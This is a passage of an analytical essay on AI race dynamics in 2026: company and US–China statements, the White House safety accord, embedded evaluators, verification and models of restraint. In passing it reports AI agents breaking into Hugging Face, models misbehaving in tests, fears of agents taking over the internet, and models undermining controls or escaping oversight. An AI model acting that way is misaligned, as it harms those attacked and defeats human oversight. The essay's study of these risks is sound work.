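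None of this would settle who could control superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect even the best developer's methods to fail on superintelligence, and tests on weaker systems can't prove them wrong. But changes in the gap between careful and careless developers as models become more capable would still be evidence. If the gap shrinks because careful developers are getting worse, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, while a gap that grows because the careful developers' methods keep working would support Amodei.

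There is much less evidence for comparing countries. Both models that misbehaved in AISI's test came from American companies, and none of these studies compares an American government project with a Chinese one. An American official who thinks China is more likely to lose control of superintelligence could be right, but would be relying mostly on a general impression of the two countries. The United States had about as much evidence that it was ready for a pandemic when it ranked first in the world for pandemic preparedness.

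## What have AI developers and governments done about a risk they call shared?

Several of the leading AI companies exist because their founders did not trust somebody else to build the technology. In 2026 the heads of some of those companies began saying that they all faced the same danger and should all slow down. The American and Chinese governments started to talk about AI safety too, but President Trump kept treating a Chinese victory as the main threat. The results were mostly statements and promises.

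### Why did the rival companies begin?

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They wrote in their announcement that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

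OpenAI's founders held a control belief, but they feared domination at least as much as an accident. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they all worried that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create one. The email became public through Musk's later dispute with OpenAI.

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Looking back in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to "authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. By his account, Anthropic therefore set out to show that a company could be careful and still make money. Musk started xAI in 2023 and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, each presenting his company as a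 safer alternative to the existing ones.

Any of these founders may have been right about the company he left or feared. But distrust of one developer had led to four more, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. The founders also had ordinary reasons to start a company, and a safety mission helps with recruitment, so their statements at the time are only weak evidence of their motives.

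In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise could lead rivals to cooperate, but OpenAI would first have to judge a rival careful enough, and a company founded on distrust of its rivals is unlikely to do so.

### What happened in 2026?

| When | What happened | How far it went |
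|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of rival companies ask the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI | Statement |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and offers outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic | Statement and promise |
| 12–13 September | Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agree with him | Statement |
| 13–14 September | Trump plays down the need for limits | Statement |
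| Late September | The US and China hold talks on AI, and agree to hold more and to open a channel for incidents | Talks held, the rest promised |
| 26–29 September | Trump rejects working with China on AI | Statement |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House | Promise |
| Mid-November | The US moves to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Change in conduct, towards more rivalry |
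| November | Trump and Xi discuss "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen | Statement |
| Autumn | Chinese developers publish more safety tests and restrict some models | Change in conduct |

### Did the companies come to see the danger as shared?

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories from rival companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems' abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control.

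They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Sutskever added that a slowdown would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

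John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a trust game, common knowledge can remove a reason to race. After July, it was much harder for any of these companies to believe that only its own researchers were worried.

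Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

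Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that every leading company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", and called it a mistake to treat the attack as proof that OpenAI was careless. He was asking his competitors and his own staff not to assume they were safer than OpenAI. Anthropic had some reason not to make that assumption, since its own models had caused similar, less severe incidents.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Companies could keep training models throughout, but they would have to take enough time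 to make the models safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

Within a day of Amodei's essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman and Musk agreed publicly. Hassabis had already supported having the ability to slow down, as a Google scientist noted in her comment on the July statement. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for "voluntary slowdowns" a few days before the essay.

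Two other executives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played down fears of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers compete to buy, so a slowdown would cost it money whatever Huang thinks of the danger. Zuckerberg's own chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement.

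Martin describes the companies as being in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would help only in a trust game, a more hopeful situation in which each company would slow down if it expected the other to. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things, though, because it would like its rivals to slow down and gives up little by calling for everyone to do so.

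Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic made a real one when it agreed, before its rivals did, to let outsiders watch its training methods. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing because of safety concerns, which is also a sacrifice. Improving models more slowly would be a much larger one, and there is little sign that any company has done it. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that by late November, employees at both companies were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely, so the models had evidently kept improving. This doesn't break Amodei's word, since he had not promised to halt training, but it suggests that the pressures he described remain.

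Even in Amodei's essay, the sense of shared danger is weaker between countries than between American companies. He treats an accident at OpenAI as a warning to Anthropic. When he discusses other countries, he promises that a coordinated slowdown would preserve "the United States' lead in AI". That promise makes the plan more likely to win support in Washington, but a Chinese official might reasonably read it as a proposal that China stay behind.

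### Why did Trump refuse to slow down?

The day after the essay appeared, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. On 26 September he compared the fear of AI to other things he considered hoaxes, such as global warming.

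These remarks express at least three beliefs. The boast about a strong president and his suggestion in Ireland that winning would help to deal with the risks are both control beliefs. The talk of hoaxes expresses doubt about the science. "Whoever wins AI wins" expresses a belief that the winner's advantage is enormous.

Trump warned that China might win. Someone with a strong control belief would probably have warned that China might lose control of its AI, which Trump did not do. Doubt and the winner's advantage therefore explain his position better than the control belief does, though he may have added that belief as a boast.

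Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is a clearer example of someone who accepts the danger but fears China more. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Later that month he told an interviewer that with too much regulation, "we'll lose the race to China".

Trump cited America's lead as a reason to keep going. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said on 26 September, "We're leading by a lot," and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This is a sensible argument against sharing technology but a poor one against caution, because a country that is far ahead gives up less by being careful.

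In the earlier example based on the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader held back even when its rival raced, provided a catastrophe was at least about 1.4 times as bad as winning was good. If the leader thinks its own risk is 5% and the rival's is still 15%, a catastrophe has to be about 42 times as bad before it holds back. So a government that is far ahead and still won't slow down probably thinks the danger is small, or trusts itself to avoid it, since its lead alone doesn't explain the refusal.

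Another possible reason is that a president who endorsed a slowdown could have damaged the economy shortly before the midterm elections. According to Martin, forecasters expect AI investment to reach as much as 2.5% of American output next year, and AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between 17 and 20 September, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, which reports the poll, also notes that Senate talks on regulation had stalled.

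### What did the White House accord ask of the companies?

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", his new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a board committee should ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

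The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Under an executive order from June, the government had already asked developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but that was voluntary too.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which may be why everyone could sign. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger, signed alongside Amodei, who had told the UN Security Council six days earlier that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Since the agreement was acceptable to people with such different beliefs, it probably requires little of any of them.

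The agreement could still be useful. The outside auditors could supply the missing comparison between developers if they shared their tests and published the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and worried companies could use those meetings to find out what their rivals are willing to do.

### What did the United States and China agree?

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, their officials held the two countries' first official AI dialogue in about two years. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public at the time.

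After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would continue the dialogue, meet again by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in the talks before the summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but nobody explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

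A hotline is a modest form of cooperation. It can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which matters a great deal if AI agents escape a test and break into foreign computers. The hotline shows that both governments fear starting a war by mistake. But a government with no intention of slowing AI development would want one too, so the hotline isn't evidence that either would slow down to prevent a loss of control.

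Trump made his own position much clearer within days. On 29 September, hours before the accord, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. He added that the United States already worked with China "in so many ways".

In mid-November the Trump administration moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it.

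Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account had one line on the subject, which was that the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders wanted humans to remain involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, in which they agreed only that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

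Xi had agreed to something similar in November 2024, when he and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments can accept such a rule fairly easily, because leaders already want to keep that power for themselves. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who covers Asian technology, calls this kind of rule "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

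### What does China want?

Xi said in July that the world must keep AI under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to putting one country's security above that of others. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) traces the objection to American export controls, which Washington had justified on national security grounds. Chinese officials fear that AI safety will become another excuse for holding their country back. A social media account connected with the state broadcaster warned of this before the September talks.

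China would prefer to write the rules in a wider forum. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and supports two initiatives at the United Nations. Asia Times reported that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. It also reported that Chinese commentators claimed the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

A country that is behind in AI has good reason to ask for cooperation even if it isn't worried about the danger, because it gains if the leading country slows down or shares what it knows. Xi has also not offered to slow down. In Shenzhen he urged the region to use more AI, which he called one of "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

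China's domestic policy is better evidence, because the government gains less from it in negotiations. In September the government published the third version of its AI safety framework, which explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI systems from development to retirement. Earlier Chinese rules mostly concerned what AI systems could say, but according to Concordia AI, a research group that reports on AI safety in China, the concern has shifted to what they can do.

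Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published any safety results with a release over the past year, by Concordia's count, but several did more this autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the most serious risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

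The companies changed their conduct without a treaty. Fear could explain the changes, but so could customers, foreign regulators and the prospect of a new Chinese law. The Chinese government may also have its own motive. Thorbecke thinks a ruling party obsessed with control has little reason to leave machines unchecked if they could threaten its power. Chinese officials still dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering, so the Chinese and American governments may agree more on practical precautions than on what could go wrong.

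### Is the race mostly an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is largely an American narrative. He sees little evidence that the Chinese government has been pursuing superintelligence, and argues that the narrative could bring about such a race.

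The companies' history supports him. In 2015, Altman wanted to beat Google, and Anthropic's founders left one American company to start another. Thorbecke observes that American executives often say China leaves them no choice, though the strongest pressure since ChatGPT's release seems to have come from one another. If China stopped work on AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers and researchers.

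The AI rivalry between the United States and China may be less of a fiction than it was. People in China are taking advanced AI seriously, and some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, recently said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. A Shanghai laboratory has tested five leading open models and found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape human control. According to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more American restrictions will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which could make the rivalry real.

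American officials have much better evidence that Chinese companies are trying to build powerful AI than that the Chinese state has a project to dominate the world with it. Yet they usually cite the rivalry as if it were such a state project.

### What else could explain the gap between words and conduct?

Anthropic and OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to slow down alone. In September both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Anthropic went public in November. Investors would not welcome a company that let its rivals overtake it. This pressure explains the companies' lack of action quite well, but it explains their warnings less well, because telling investors that the whole industry should slow down is unlikely to raise a company's share price.

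The warnings may be advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Critics have for years accused Amodei of hype, and they have also accused him of wanting regulations that would protect established companies. Anthropic repeated its warning about humanity in its prospectus, but this is weak evidence that the company means it, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose every risk they can think of. If the warnings were only publicity, though, the companies would probably avoid anything embarrassing or harmful to their business. It is hard to explain as publicity why they would offer access to outside evaluators and publish their own models' break-ins.

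Antitrust law may explain the form of the companies' promises. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Common safety standards, which the White House accord contains, are easier to defend in court than a joint limit on the pace of development. But the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, and it doesn't explain the government's refusal, since the government could have asked Congress to change the law.

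Distrust is the usual explanation for the limited cooperation between the United States and China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, warns that without more openness each side will assume that the other is sacrificing safety in "a reckless race". This explanation fits what Chinese commentators say about American motives, but it fits Trump less well. He objected to making an agreement at all, because the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it there. If his main worry had been cheating, he would have asked how to verify an agreement.

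## What could make restraint in AI possible while rivals disagree?

If two rivals each believe they are safer than the other, they may never agree on which of them is right, so most proposals for restraint do not depend on that agreement. Some would give both sides better evidence about the danger. Others would leave their beliefs as they are and change what the winner gains, what each side can check, or what happens to a country that races ahead.

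### Would it help to share evidence of failures?

AI companies could report their incidents to each other, test each other's models, or let outsiders work inside the companies. Whether this leads to restraint depends on whose failures it reveals. In the earlier worked example, a state that puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 15% will race if its rival does, however bad the catastrophe would be. If evidence of its own failures raised the 5% to 15%, it would hold back if the catastrophe were at least about nine times as bad as winning was good.

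A company already knows about its own incidents, so publishing them mostly informs its rivals, who learn that another company has been careless. A state that puts its own risk and its rival's at 15% each, and then raises its estimate for the rival to 30%, will race against that rival however severe the catastrophe would be. Amodei asked every company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, in an attempt to prevent this reaction.

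Reports are more useful when they reveal a cause that all the companies share, such as similar training methods. Even then, they help mainly if the rival is holding back. Suppose such a report doubles the confident state's risk estimates, to 10% for itself and 30% for its rival. If the rival holds back, the state will now do the same once the catastrophe is 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 6.8 times. If the rival races, the state will still race too, because it still thinks it is much safer than its rival.

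When rival companies test each other's models, each hears about problems with its own from people who have a strong reason to look hard for them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 and published the results. A rival also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds, so the company being tested would need to see the full record of the tests.

Tests of a finished model miss some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. A model that a company is still using only internally might also tamper with its successor's training.

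### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR has started work at Anthropic on these terms. It also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

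In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but according to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR had kept the right to disclose the removal. A rival can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

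The verdict may still be useful to a rival that trusts METR. OpenAI has also signed an agreement with METR, so METR may soon have seen inside both companies. If both let it publish a comparison, each would have better evidence about which is more careful than it could get by watching the other compete.

### Can better safety make a race more dangerous?

Evaluators and safety researchers also help developers fix faults, and this can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a risky technology while they are still learning how to use it safely. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it has. A disaster hurts both states. Losing the race is less bad than a disaster, and how bad it is depends on what the paper calls enmity.

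Suppose one state is slightly ahead, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and the other settings match one of the paper's illustrations. According to the formulas, if deploying the most powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, neither state deploys it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If researchers then cut the 22% to 15%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%.

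The objection is weaker when rivals are already deploying their most powerful systems, because safety improvements can't then make them less cautious, and every improvement lowers the risk. AI companies are partly in this position. They already compete to release new models, but a modest safety improvement could persuade them to also release models that reportedly worry their own employees. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety improvement until they can reduce the risk substantially.

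If an evaluator discovers that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer has a reason to wait.

But accurate beliefs may not be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. A company that sees the danger clearly might also choose the unsafe option if it expects to lose everything by coming second.

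### Would sharing the prize help?

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can raise or lower the chance of disaster, but making defeat less harmful never raises it. In the example above, if losing is 15% as bad as a disaster instead of 30%, both states can wait until the technology is completely safe, and the chance of disaster falls from 16% to zero. This result assumes that the technology can become completely safe and that both states will eventually recognise when it has, which is optimistic for superintelligence.

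Rivals could make defeat less damaging by promising the loser a share of the profits, access to the winner's AI systems, or a say in how the winner uses them. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is one such promise.

The winner might not keep its promise to share superintelligence, and no court could force it to. Aschenbrenner's timing makes this worse, because China would have the least power to make the United States keep its promise once an American victory was certain.

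A promise to share the prize has some effect even when a state doubts it will be kept. In the example with two equal rivals and no promise, a state joins a restrained rival once the severity of the catastrophe reaches 1.6. If the winner is certain to give the loser 30% of the prize, that threshold falls to 0.8. If the state thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will keep the promise, the threshold is 1.2.

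The loser would be safer getting its share before the race ends. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid for new chemicals as countries switched to them, and AI rivals could likewise build and run some data centres together from the start. Agreements to pool resources are already easy to check, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because members of a joint institution can normally see what it does with their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries central to its members' security.

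Giving a rival chips or technical knowledge to use on its own is harder, because the giver has to accept the risk that the rival will use them against it. The United States, which has been tightening limits on China's access to chips, is unlikely to accept this risk soon.

Sharing the prize also has little effect on a government that races mainly to keep AI out of careless hands. The state that puts the risks at 5% and 15% would race against a racing rival even if the loser got as much as the winner. Sharing has more effect if the rival holds back, since a promised 30% share then lowers from 6.8 to 4.4 the severity at which the state will hold back too.

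### What could inspectors check in 2026?

MIRI's research *Summary* (2026) explains that, to verify a limit on AI, a government needs to know where its rival's AI chips are, how the rival uses them, and what the resulting systems can do. Satellites and spies can reveal large data centres and their power supplies, but not reliably what the chips inside are computing.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work.

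| Agreement | Could states verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Give another state chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Limit what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Limit AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

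The fourth row matters most for a slowdown. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would let a state prove it was following the rules without showing its rival any secrets.

1. Inspectors from both states check the hardware in a data centre and then monitor it.
2. While the chips work, the hardware produces a short code for each piece of data. The code does not reveal the data, but it later proves whether someone has handed over the same data or a substitute.
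3. The owner takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard.
4. Software there confirms that the data match the codes, tests them against the agreed rules, and releases only the result.

The rival can also keep its tests secret, so the owner cannot prepare a system that passes them but breaks the rules in other ways.

Parts of this already work. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has run a demonstration with AISI and Anthropic in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data that none of them revealed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks companies and regulators could use this method widely today. But the method depends on security features in commercial chips, and he would not count on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

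The method could also ease the problem with METR's report. If software could confirm a claim about Anthropic's confidential data, a rival could trust the claim without seeing anything that would help it move faster.

More ambitious tests are still small. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of chips (a big data centre has thousands), and a startup called Lucid Computing has invited a government-funded team to attack its equipment and publish the results, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. They hope to prove that a set of chips is only running existing models and not training new ones, or that the model in use has passed certain tests. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has an incentive to be optimistic.

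Even perfect checks on known data centres would miss a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways of checking and warns that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Even if checks proved that a developer had followed the rules, the rules might not be strict enough to make its AI safe.

Time is the more pressing difficulty. Harack and colleagues think some of the necessary equipment might take only several months of focused work, but they expect a full system to take years and to require governments that want one. A full system would come too late for the disaster Amodei fears could happen within 6 to 12 months.

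ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves is harder still. A speed limit would restrict what data centres compute, and states cannot yet verify that.

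He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. If he is right, a rival that cheated would also gain little, and governments could accept imperfect checks. But if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a small lead gained by cheating could grow into a large one.

Trump objected to a deal with China because he wanted to keep the American lead, so verification, which addresses distrust, would not answer his objection.

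### Could threats hold rivals back?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to start restraining each other by threatening sabotage, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If a state saw a rival's AI project becoming a threat to its security, it could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to build an AI system that threatened the other. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

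Under the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the threat of attacks on data centres would expose both sides to the same kind of loss, as mutual vulnerability did in the Cold War. Even a government that was certain it could control its AI would still expect to lose its data centres. The proposal therefore doesn't require governments to agree about loss of control. Each government only has to fear its rival's victory enough to make its own threat believable.

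*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would be far more dangerous to carry out and so less credible. But developers also need that security because it is their main protection against theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think threats might slow AI progress but doubt that threats could stop it permanently.

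A government would also have to judge from outside how close its rival was to superintelligence. It might mistakenly attack a harmless project, and a state that feared such an attack might hide its work or hurry to finish. Of these proposals, this is the one that could cause a catastrophe even if AI turned out to be safe.

### Did anyone follow Anthropic?

A company that doesn't want to wait for an agreement can restrain itself first and hope that others copy it. When Anthropic promised in September to accept embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

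On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI limited what they may see but agreed to let them describe those limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but points out that they will not get the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

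OpenAI therefore went part of the way within about two months. The accord also commits Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to outside checks, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

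Using evaluators was a fairly easy step for rivals to copy, because evaluators need not slow a company down. In November Amodei proposed a law that would go further and include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily. If rivals matched a step that delayed them by months, that would be much stronger evidence that one company's example can start a general slowdown.

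Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic tries to lead by example by staying ahead, it encourages others to race as well as to be careful. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify this, and notes that a company can set an example from second place.

The race experiment gives some support to showing restraint first, because participants responded to what their opponent had just done. But the participants who were behind were also the most inclined to be unsafe, so a leader's restraint may have the least effect on the rivals it most needs to influence. Stafford and colleagues find a similar danger when losing is very harmful and the state that is behind still has a fair chance of winning. That state cuts corners, but becomes more careful if it catches up. A leader that slows down enough to let others catch up might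 therefore make them safer, although in other models close races are the most dangerous.

### Which proposals need agreement about the danger?

| Proposal | What rivals would have to agree on | Whom it would probably not move |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence and evaluators | Whose tests to trust | A government that dismisses the danger |
| Sharing the prize | How to divide it and who guarantees it | One that races to keep AI from a careless rival |
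| Verification | That restraint by both is better than racing alone | One that would race even against a restrained rival |
| Threats of sabotage | Nothing | One that thinks it can hide or defend its project |
| Acting first | Nothing at the start | One that gains more by pulling ahead |

Of these proposals, verification depends most on agreement about the danger. Each rival needs only to think that a catastrophe would be bad enough to make mutual restraint worthwhile, even if they disagree about which of them is safer. Sharing the prize and threatening sabotage could both influence a government that thinks AI is perfectly safe, because it still cares about money and about losing its data centres. Shared evidence is the only proposal meant to create agreement, so it alone might make the others less necessary.

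The proposals are stronger together. Suppose the state that puts its own risk at 5% has been convinced by inspectors that its rival is holding back. With a reliable promise of 30% of the prize to the loser, the state will hold back too if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 4.4 times as bad as winning would be good. If evaluators then convince it that its own risk is 10%, that threshold falls to 1.7 times, even if it still believes it is safer than its rival.
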